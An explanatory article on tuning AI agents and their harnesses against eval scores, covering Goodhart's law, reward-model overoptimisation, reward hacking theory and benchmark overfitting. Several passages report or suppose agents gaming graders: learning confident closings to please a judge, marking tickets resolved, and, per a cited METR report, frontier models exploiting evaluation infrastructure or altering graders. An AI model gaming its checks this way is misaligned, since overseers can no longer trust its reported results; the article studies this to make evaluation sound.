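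Limits on token use keep a search from raising accuracy just by lengthening prompts and adding model calls. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) includes a cap on tokens per task and a ban on regressions in its formal objective. Meta-Harness lets the developer choose from a frontier of harnesses that trade accuracy against input length. In text classification, its most accurate harness scored 48.6% and added about 45,500 characters to the model's input, while the one that added the least text scored 40.1% with about 5,400.

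Human review catches problems that these numbers don't measure. LangChain's reviewers often find instructions that fit only the optimisation set. Trivedy says these don't harm performance elsewhere but waste tokens. The blender exception in the refund shop would do harm, though, and a reviewer who knows the policy would quickly reject it.

### Training the model itself

A team can also leave the harness alone and train the model on graded tasks by reinforcement learning. In one common method, GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each score $R_i$ with the group's average:

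$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If two of eight attempts at Dana's refund pass, they get a value of about +1.7 and the failures get about −0.6. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the scores give the model nothing to learn from.

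The basic method uses only the score, so it also reinforces useless steps in a successful attempt. GEPA's language model can read that the agent used the wrong date and write a rule about it, whereas GRPO must find the better behaviour through many small adjustments. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two with Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks. GEPA used about 3,900 trials on average and raised the mean score from 45.2% to 54.9%. GRPO used 24,000 and reached 48.9%, though it beat GEPA on one set of competition maths problems. Other teams train with hundreds of thousands of trials, so the comparison shows that GEPA learns faster from few trials but leaves open whether it would stay ahead with many more.

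Those extra trials also create far more opportunities to exploit flaws in the graders. A harness search may test 15 or 60 candidates, while 24,000 trials in groups of eight give the model 3,000 chances to learn what earns a higher score. If the judge favours confident closing messages, the model can gradually learn to write them without anyone adding an instruction that a reviewer could reject.

A sentence in the refund agent's prompt affects only that agent, but training changes the model's weights, which it uses for every task. If the shop trains the model to close tickets quickly and then uses it to answer product questions, the model may answer those hastily too. The team can delete a bad sentence from a prompt, but to remove a habit from the weights it has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

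## Why an optimised score stops tracking its goal

The refund team's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, whether the team raises it by editing a prompt or by training the model. Long before anyone tuned an agent, economists and social scientists described how a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. For instance, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with one measure of the money supply. If it restricts that kind of money to hold down spending, banks and borrowers can switch to forms of credit that the measure leaves out, which weakens the relationship. The American social scientist Donald Campbell similarly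 wrote in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is usually cited to a 1997 essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

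Goodhart wrote about a statistical relationship that breaks down, and Campbell wrote about people who corrupt an indicator. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes both and argues that the term "Goodhart's law" covers at least four mechanisms.

### Four ways for score and goal to separate

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who can't observe the goal $G$ and must choose among options using a metric $M$, for example by accepting every option with $M \ge c$ for some threshold $c$. For the refund team, the options are versions of the agent, $M$ is a version's suite score, and $G$ is how well that version would handle all the shop's conversations.

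In the regressional mechanism, selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else contributed to it, including luck. If the team tries 20 wordings of the refund policy and keeps the one with the highest score, luck probably raised that score.

The extremal mechanism occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at unusual values. Suppose the team's early versions took between 8 and 15 turns per conversation, and the quicker ones were better because they asked fewer pointless questions. The team adds points for brevity. Tuning brings the average down to three turns, and the agent no longer asks which item broke. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The team may have fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, just as a wind gauge can read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built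 for.

Causal failures occur when someone raises the indicator in a way that doesn't raise the goal. Versions of the agent that look up the refund policy might make better decisions because careful instructions cause both the lookups and the better decisions. If the team adds a point for calling the policy tool, the agent may call it in every conversation and ignore the policy text. In the crudest case, the agent sets the metric directly, for example by marking every ticket "resolved". Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failures can happen even to people who understood the original relationship correctly, because their own action changes it. For example, building enough windmills in one place slows the wind that made the site attractive.

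The adversarial mechanism requires another party with different goals. Customers may learn that the word "cracked" gets a quick refund. A vendor who knows that the shop chooses agents by their τ-bench scores can tune its product for τ-bench. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A model in training can act like the breeders if it finds a way the team never considered to raise the score.

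*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad and that the regressional case doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems right, since Goodhart described a relationship that collapses, whereas a lucky winner only does worse than its score suggested. The mechanisms are also hard to tell apart from results. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, call the four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" and ask for evidence of the mechanism itself. If the refund agent's score rises from 70% to 85% and complaints stay the same, any of the four could be responsible. The team can check for luck by running the winner on new tasks. It can also have people grade the unusually short conversations, block the extra calls to the policy tool to see whether decisions get worse,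 and read the transcripts for attempts to influence the grader.

### Selecting on a noisy score

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Let $u$ be a version's score and $q$ its true quality, both measured from the average version, and let $n$ be luck, so that $u = q + n$. Assume that $q$ and $n$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances $V_q$ and $V_n$. Once the team has observed $u$, the probability density of each possible quality $q$ is proportional to

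$$\exp\left(-\frac{q^2}{2V_q}-\frac{(u-q)^2}{2V_n}\right).$$

The first term makes extreme quality unlikely and the second makes extreme luck unlikely. The result is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero: $-q/V_q + (u-q)/V_n = 0$. Solving for $q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid u] = u\cdot\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_n}.$$

When the team compared versions A and B on the same 100 tasks, the difference had a standard error of 4.3 points. Luck therefore contributes a standard deviation of about 3.1 points to each version's score, or $V_n \approx 9.4$. Suppose the true pass rates of the candidate prompts vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, so $V_q = 4$. The fraction is then $4/13.4$, or about 0.3, so a prompt that scores 80% has an expected true pass rate of 73%.

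Trying more prompts widens the gap between the winner's score and its quality:

| Prompts tried | Expected score of the winner | Its expected true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.3% | 71.3% |
| 20 | 76.8% | 72.0% |
| 100 | 79.2% | 72.7% |

The true pass rate still rises from row to row. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, because the fraction in the formula is positive, but the team should expect quality to improve by less than the score does.

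It can waste a lot of trials, though. Testing 100 prompts on 100 tasks takes 10,000 trials. With 8,000 trials, the team could test 20 prompts on 400 tasks each, which cuts $V_n$ to a quarter. The winner would score only about 74.7%, but its expected true pass rate would be 73.0%, higher than in any row of the table.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical work, calls this form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat and gives Bayes' rule as the remedy, which the formula above applies. If every version ran on the same tasks, multiplying all the scores by 0.3 corrects the team's expectations but doesn't change which version wins. The correction can change the winner when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a prompt that scored 80% on 25 tasks has an expected true rate of 71%, which is lower than the 73.8% expected for a prompt that scored 76% on 400 tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant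 still consider this mechanism unavoidable, because some disappointment remains with any imperfect metric.

### When quality starts to fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured a case in which further optimisation made the results worse. It studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train chatbots to score well with such a model, much as the refund team might train its agent against an LLM judge. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the humans, because collecting enough human verdicts to track how quality changed with optimisation would have cost too much. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of the gold model's verdicts on pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues then optimised a chatbot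 against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether its answers had improved.

They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ selection, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. Gao and colleagues expressed how far each method had moved the chatbot's behaviour as a KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

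$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the gains erode. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ would work best at a KL divergence of 4, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from more would yield worse answers on average while their proxy scores kept rising, so a team that watched only the proxy couldn't tell it had passed the peak.

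Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. With larger proxies, gold scores peaked higher and declined less. More training data generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot had about the same effect on gold scores as stopping early. KL divergence also grew at very different rates under the two optimisation methods, so a safe distance for one is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

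Independent normal noise can't explain a curve that turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy scores longer answers higher, and optimisation leads to answers much longer than any in those comparisons. They didn't expect adversarial effects because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That assumption is now outdated. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report that frontier models exploited evaluation infrastructure or visible test cases instead of doing the task.

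The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels could help. If developers cover the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds and train a new proxy on new verdicts before each round, the final gold score is higher by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. The refund team could similarly relabel transcripts and revise the judge after each round of tuning. This would reduce the decline described by $\beta$ but not the ordinary disappointment from noise.

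*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgments served as the measure of true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves too, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

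$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, more optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Under the proposed rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

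All three papers measure single answers and use a model in place of human judgement. They are good evidence that true quality can peak while a proxy keeps rising, but the refund team can't use their constants to find its own peak.

### Rare but large errors

The regression formula assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes large errors rare. Grader faults may not follow that pattern. Suppose one candidate prompt in a hundred triggers a fault that adds 25 points to its score and changes nothing else. A prompt that scores 80% almost certainly got there through quality and ordinary luck, so its expected true pass rate is still 73%. A prompt that scores 95% almost certainly triggered the fault. It would otherwise have scored 70%, which is also its expected true pass rate, so the prompt that scored 80% is the better choice. Above a score of about 85%, the fault is the more likely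 explanation. The chance that at least one candidate triggers the fault is 18% with 20 candidates and 63% with 100.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out how bad this can get. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. Imagine keeping only the options with $U$ above a threshold $t$, and then raising $t$ further and further. If the error is independent of $V$ and has a sufficiently light tail, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit. But if the error's tail is heavy, and enough heavier than that of $V$, then

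$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Suppose a score is the sum of an option's true quality and an error. If both have light tails, an extremely high score most likely comes from high quality combined with a favourable error. With a heavy-tailed error, it most likely comes from one enormous error and reveals almost nothing about quality, so the highest-scoring options are no better on average than options picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds an even worse result when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, because the score and the goal are then negatively correlated among the top scores.

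Developers often try to limit such damage by keeping the trained model close to the original in KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can behave as before nearly all the time but very occasionally produce an output that mistakenly receives an enormous reward. This can make its average reward arbitrarily high while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

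A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so its errors are limited, and Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. The 25-point fault is a milder failure that fits within those bounds. The refund team would be more exposed if it scored the agent by money saved. One wrongly refused claim for $20,000 would then add more to the score than 300 correct refusals of $64 claims. Capping each claim's contribution would help, but it would also hide differences between large and small mistakes.

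Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. A search for text with unusually high rewards produced only small gains, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. They therefore think that errors that depend on quality, rather than heavy tails, caused the decline in Gao's experiments. In one of their examples, $V$ has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right except when $V$ is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to mediocre options because only those can have a large positive error. An LLM judge that is accurate about clear successes and failures but erratic about muddled conversations could have the same effect. Li found that judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents, which also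 suggests that graders' errors depend on the agent.

### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer could raise a proxy with no risk of lowering the true value. They call a proxy and a goal hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

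where $J_1$ is the expected proxy score and $J_2$ the expected true value. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then look like progress and do harm. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses the example of a robot that cleans three rooms, and the same reasoning applies to a refund agent with three duties: verifying the customer's identity, refunding the right amount and explaining the decision. Suppose each duty is worth one point to the shop. If the suite checks only identity, an agent that only verifies identity scores 1 and is worth 1, while an agent that performs only the other two duties scores 0 and is worth 2. The score is a hackable proxy because the agent with the higher score is worth less. If the suite checks both identity and amount, no agent can score higher than another while being worth less, provided that each agent performs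 each duty either always or never.

Language model agents don't always act the same way in the same situation. Suppose one agent always explains its decision, verifies identity 90% of the time, and never refunds the right amount. It scores 0.9 on the suite, but its value under the goal is 1.9. Another agent always verifies identity and does nothing else, so its score and its value are both 1. The second agent scores higher but is worth less, so the suite that looked safe is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value. This is because the expected values of both are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the goal weigh any two things differently, doing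 slightly more of one thing and less of the other can raise the proxy's value while lowering the goal's. The problem remains even among policies that already score close to the maximum.

When there is only a finite list of policies to choose from, some useful unhackable proxy exists, subject to a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem. A team choosing among 20 fixed prompts is in this position, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the team's own eval suite is such a proxy.

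The definition is so strict that a single bad pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement clearly too restrictive and argues that a useful definition must separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that a hackable proxy won't necessarily get hacked, but their result does rule out a general guarantee based on the proxy alone. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy separately before deployment.

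### When optimising a proxy works

Teams often optimise imperfect proxies successfully. In Gao's experiments, true quality rose before it fell. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in only five of nine settings. GEPA and AutoSaddler, which tune agents automatically, both improved results on tasks outside the search.

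The theory suggests that optimising a score will improve the goal under three conditions. First, optimisation stops before performance on the goal peaks. Second, the score's errors are small, with no rare large ones, and don't depend much on the behaviour that tuning selects. Third, the score tracks the goal causally, so the available ways of raising it also do what the user wants. Some agent evals meet these conditions much better than others.

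Tuning a harness often applies only modest optimisation pressure. By the best-of-$n$ formula, choosing among 15 random candidates corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.8, and choosing among 60 to 3.1, compared with 10.0 at the upper end of Gao's experiment. But candidates in a harness search are not random, because a language model that reads transcripts and grader messages can aim its next edit at whatever raised the score. The pressure is therefore higher than the formula gives for the same number of candidates. Reinforcement learning with tens of thousands of trials can apply much more pressure.

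The size of the errors depends mostly on the grader and the tasks. A database check on a sound task makes few mistakes, but the judge in Im's experiment passed roughly nine in ten failed trials. Tests written in code can also contain large errors: OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken. Averaging over more trials reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove any of these errors.

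Evals meet the causal condition best when the grader checks the result that users care about. For example, if the grader checks that the refund table contains $64 for the right order, the agent can pass honestly by making that refund. This works only if the agent can't alter the table or the grader some other way, as some agents have done in actual runs. Points for a warm closing message or a call to the policy tool work less well, because the agent can earn them without helping anyone. Tuning can also raise the score while making the agent worse at tasks the suite leaves out, such as handling gift cards.

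A refund team that tries a dozen prompt changes and grades them with database checks therefore has fairly good reason to believe that a rising score means a better agent. Its main problem is luck, and it should expect part of each gain to disappear on new conversations. A team that trains a model for thousands of trials against a lenient judge can't trust a rising score in the same way, because the score can keep rising after the agent has started to get worse. It needs people to grade fresh transcripts at intervals during training.

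## How far agents overfit to their eval suites

Suppose the refund team writes 20 versions of the agent's prompt and runs each one once on the original 50 tasks. The wording makes no difference, and every version has a 70% chance of passing each task. One version's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/50}$, or about 6.5 points. The best of the 20 scores about 82% on average, so the team would report a gain of about 12 points even though the agent had not improved.

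With more versions, this inflation grows slowly. If the scores are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average lead of the best of $k$ equally good versions over their true pass rate is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

For 20 versions, this limit is 16 points, a little above the actual 12. With 100 versions, the winner would score about 85%.

Luck matters less in real suites, because an agent passes some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. If it always passes 25 of the 50 tasks, always fails 5 and passes the other 20 half the time, its average is still 70%, but the best of 20 versions scores only about 78%.

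Rerunning the winner on the same 50 tasks exposes this kind of luck, since its expected score goes back to 70%. But only new tasks can expose a version that merely suits those 50. If nearly all the simulated customers know their order number, a prompt that makes the agent ask for it first will do well on every rerun and badly with real customers who have lost theirs.

### How results shape the next version

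Teams usually choose each edit after seeing the result of the last one, rather than writing 20 versions in advance. This adaptive reuse of the suite lets information about the tasks into the agent's design even if nobody copies an answer.

A developer who tries 20 edits in turn, keeping those that raise the score, makes 20 decisions that depend on these 50 tasks. Those decisions can lead to $2^{20}$, or about a million, different prompts, so the limit above has to use $2^k$ in place of $k$, which raises it from 2.4 to 5.3 standard deviations. Actual inflation is usually far below this limit, but chance gains can now accumulate because each new edit builds on the last. For example, a useless edit might permanently change the results of ten tasks, each as likely to improve as to get worse. A developer who keeps such edits only when they raise the score gains on average about 1.2 tasks, or 2.5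 points, per attempt at first.

This calculation assumes that the developer learns only whether the score went up. Anyone who reads the transcripts learns much more about the tasks.

### Why older benchmarks held up

Two studies from 2019 found much less damage to the best-known machine learning benchmarks than this reasoning implies. Researchers had compared their models on the same test data for years, which should have made the benchmarks useless long ago if the reasoning held.

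In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed, and the better models' leads grew slightly. If years of reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more than older ones. They concluded that the new photographs were probably just a little harder.

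*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al.) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants could submit predictions repeatedly and see their score on one part of the test data, while their score on a hidden part determined the final ranking. The two scores were usually close, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Overfitting is more likely on agent suites than on these benchmarks for several reasons, including the suites' smaller size. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs, a thousand times as many as the refund team has tasks, so chance shifts its scores about 32 times less. If 1,000 models all had a true accuracy of 75%, the best score among them would be about 0.6 points too high by luck. For 1,000 versions of an agent with that same accuracy, tested on 50 refund tasks, the best score would be about 20 points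 too high.

The feedback is also much more detailed. A Kaggle participant received a score for each submission, while one harness evaluation in Lee, Nair and colleagues' Meta-Harness experiments can produce up to ten million tokens of logs. The optimiser can also write what it learns about a task directly into the prompt, whereas an image classifier normally learned from separate training photographs, and researchers used the test scores only to compare finished models.

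### Harness evolution on unseen terminal tasks

In harness evolution, an agent runs an automatic search, rewriting a harness to raise its score, often with a small suite and full access to transcripts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to new tasks. They ran one such method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the 89-task benchmark. The search started from a harness that gave the model only a command line. It used 45 tasks to guide changes and 10 to choose among the resulting harnesses, which left 34 for the final test.

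On average, the evolved harnesses did no better than the original on those 34 tasks. The pass rate rose from 63.3% to 64.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1% with GPT-5.4 and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% with GPT-5.4 mini.

Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but AHE's search may instead have found few useful changes. Overfitting means that gains on the tuning tasks fail to carry over, and AHE doesn't seem to have made large gains even on the tuning tasks. In a separate experiment that used all 89 tasks for both the search and the final score, it raised the average pass rate only from 67.6% to 69.7%.

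The test could also have missed a real improvement. With 34 tasks run twice each, one trial is worth about 1.5 points, so each of the changes above is roughly one trial. If the old and new harnesses disagreed as often as versions A and B of the refund agent, the standard error for one model would be at least 5 points. The choice among harnesses was even less reliable, because each of the 10 validation tasks was worth 10 points. The experiment also covers only one evolution method, run for five rounds with one trial per task. Wang and colleagues switched off the part of AHE that looks for harnesses other people have tuned for the benchmark, so that any gain would come from the search itself.

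Their other objection concerns the number of attempts. A search that runs every task five times has five chances to solve it, so Wang and colleagues compared it with other ways to use five attempts. In parallel sampling, the original agent makes five independent attempts. In sequential refinement, it reads a summary of its previous attempt before trying again. They also tested "harness scaling", which revises the harness separately for each task. The pass rates are averages over the three models:

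| Method | Without grader results | With grader results, if any of five attempts passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without grader results, the model had to choose among its parallel attempts itself, and the other methods used their last attempt or harness. Parallel sampling beat harness evolution in both settings. Much of the benchmark gain credited to a better harness can therefore come from trying each task more often. Small differences in the table mean little, because two measurements of GPT-5.4 mini with the original harness gave 59.4% and 56.9%.

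The comparison is less decisive for a team choosing how to run its agent. Repeated attempts don't suit live refunds. Sampling also costs five times as much for every customer, whereas the shop would pay for a harness search once and could use any better harness it found for all its customers.

### Gains on unfamiliar games

Wang and colleagues suspected that harness evolution can do little to improve results on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve. So they also tested harness scaling on games with more room for improvement.

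ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, and its score depends partly on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their memory, instructions and tools while playing, within a limit of 2,000 actions. On the 25 public games, these agents averaged 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, while agents that could revise only their play averaged 43.3 and 21.1. Some agents wrote useful tools, such as one that finds the differences between successive images of the game.

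Scores on five simulation games from EdgeBench, with 12 hours for each, rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. However, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on two of the five games.

In both experiments, Wang and colleagues scored the agent on the same single game it had adapted its harness to. That is a fair test of learning during a long task, but it doesn't show that the harness would help elsewhere. A refund agent would have a similar advantage if it could practise on Dana's complaint before answering her.

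### Studies in which tuning carried over

The largest test on new tasks had a better result. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned a harness for GPT-5.4 on 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on the other 450. Their method, HarnessCompass, raised the pass rate from 54.0% to 66.0% on the tuning tasks and from 51.6% to 60.4% on the new ones. AHE, starting from the same harness, reached 63.0% on the tuning tasks and 54.7% on the new ones.

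Nearly three quarters of HarnessCompass's gain therefore carried over, as did about a third of AHE's. If the versions disagreed as often as A and B, the standard error with 450 tasks would be about 2 points. HarnessCompass's 8.8-point gain is well beyond that, but AHE's 3.1-point gain could still be luck.

HarnessCompass forbids edits that mention a particular task, test or private function from the software under repair. The editing model must also check whether each edit would still help with a task from a library it has never seen. With this restriction alone, the harness scored 62.0% on the tuning tasks and 58.4% on new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues also asked the agent after each failed trial what had hindered it, the tuning score rose to 66.0%, but the score on new tasks fell to 55.8%. A team that looked only at the tuning score would have chosen the worse harness. The complete method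 also tunes the code and the written guidance separately before merging them, which raised the score on new tasks to 60.4%.

The final harness also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the search. Its pass rate rose by 3.4 points on the new tasks and by 8.0 on the 50 tuning tasks. The gap suggests that the harness still slightly overfitted the tuning tasks, although it amounts to only two or three tasks. The new tasks also closely resemble the old ones. All 500 come from the same twelve software projects, and 231 of them concern Django, a web framework, so a change that helps only with Django would still raise the score on the new tasks.

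Meta-Harness's coding result came from the same 89 tasks that had guided the search, but Lee, Nair and colleagues tested its other harnesses on new material. They tried a text classification harness developed on three datasets on nine others, covering subjects such as news topics and emotions. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE, the best hand-designed alternative, and had the highest score or tied for it on six of the nine. The harness still received labelled examples from each new dataset, so only its way of storing and presenting examples carried over.

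The maths harness also helped models other than GPT-OSS-20B, the one used to select it. GPT-OSS-20B gained 3.0 points on 200 new problems, while four other models gained about 5 on average.

*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides less precise evidence. It stores diagnoses of earlier successes and failures and uses them to adjust the harness for each new task. On 18 Terminal-Bench tasks kept out of the search, it raised the success rate from 72.2% to 80.6%, a difference of one and a half tasks. All six other models tested also did better with the learned harness, by 4 to 23 points. These consistent gains are encouraging, but they aren't six independent confirmations, because all six models attempted the same 18 tasks with the same harness.

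Huang and colleagues also tried the Terminal-Bench harness on six other benchmarks. Scores rose noticeably on three and changed little or not at all on the rest. The largest increase was on SWE-bench Pro, from 70.6% to 76.5%. These percentages match 12 and 13 out of 17, so the increase may come from solving one more task.

### Gains that fade or reverse

In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tuned harnesses for agents that move through rooms and handle objects in a simulator. They tuned on half the tasks and tested on the other half. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, navigation success on the test half rose from 66.0% to 75.3%.

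However, the second figure is the best score that any harness reached on the test half over ten rounds, so it is inflated in the same way as the best of 20 refund prompts. The published percentages are consistent with 60 trials in each of the five categories of navigation task. With that many trials, if ten harnesses were no better than the first, chance alone would still make the best score in a category about 9 points higher on average, nearly the whole gain. The real inflation is probably smaller, because successive harnesses have much in common and some tasks are always easy or always too hard. Lee, Kim and colleagues also observed that in several runs, scores on the test half levelled off or fell while scores on the search half held steady or kept rising.

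In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) asked whether an agent can be tuned again when new tasks arrive. They compared GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL, which their employer, RELAI, developed. Each method had 200 trials to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks. They then added 10 new tasks and tested every agent twice on all 22.

They rank RELAI-VCL first for transfer, but their score includes the 12 tasks used for tuning. Subtracting those leaves the following pass rates on the 10 new tasks:

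| Agent | 12 tuning tasks | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 50% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 70% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons named after particular tasks. Meta-Harness instead improved how the agent detects that a command has finished and how it handles malformed tool calls, which can help with almost any terminal task. These edits may explain the scores, although GEPA's drop is only three trials out of 20, and Meta-Harness leads RELAI-VCL by only one trial.

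Each method then had another 200 trials, this time on all 22 tasks. GEPA rose to 72.7% on the full set and RELAI-VCL to 77.3%, while Meta-Harness fell from 68.2% to 59.1%. RELAI-VCL rejects edits that break tasks the agent could already solve, which Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi credit for its steady improvement. The second round left no unseen tasks, so it can't show whether these gains carry over to new ones. GEPA's prompt had also grown to 195 lines.

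### What could explain the disagreement

Some of the disagreement may not be real. AHE gained nothing on 34 new tasks in one study and 3.1 points on 450 in another, but 34 tasks are too few to reliably distinguish these results. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the model's extended reasoning and ran AHE for 20 rounds, whereas Wang and colleagues used high reasoning effort and five rounds. A model that reasons less may benefit more from an instruction in the harness to check its work, and a longer search has more chances to find one.

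Another likely factor is whether the same mistakes recur across tasks. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tuned four parts of a small model's prompt separately and tested the results on 134 new tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Tuning only the rules for self-correction raised the success rate from 64.2% to 76.1%. On 28 tasks, only one of the two prompts succeeded, and in 22 of those it was the new one. The rules included opening closed containers before taking things out and not repeating an action that had no effect. The mistakes these rules prevent occur in many household tasks, so a rule learned on one task helps with others. In WebShop, the simulated online store, the search found no rule worth keeping, even when it used all its trials on self-correction.

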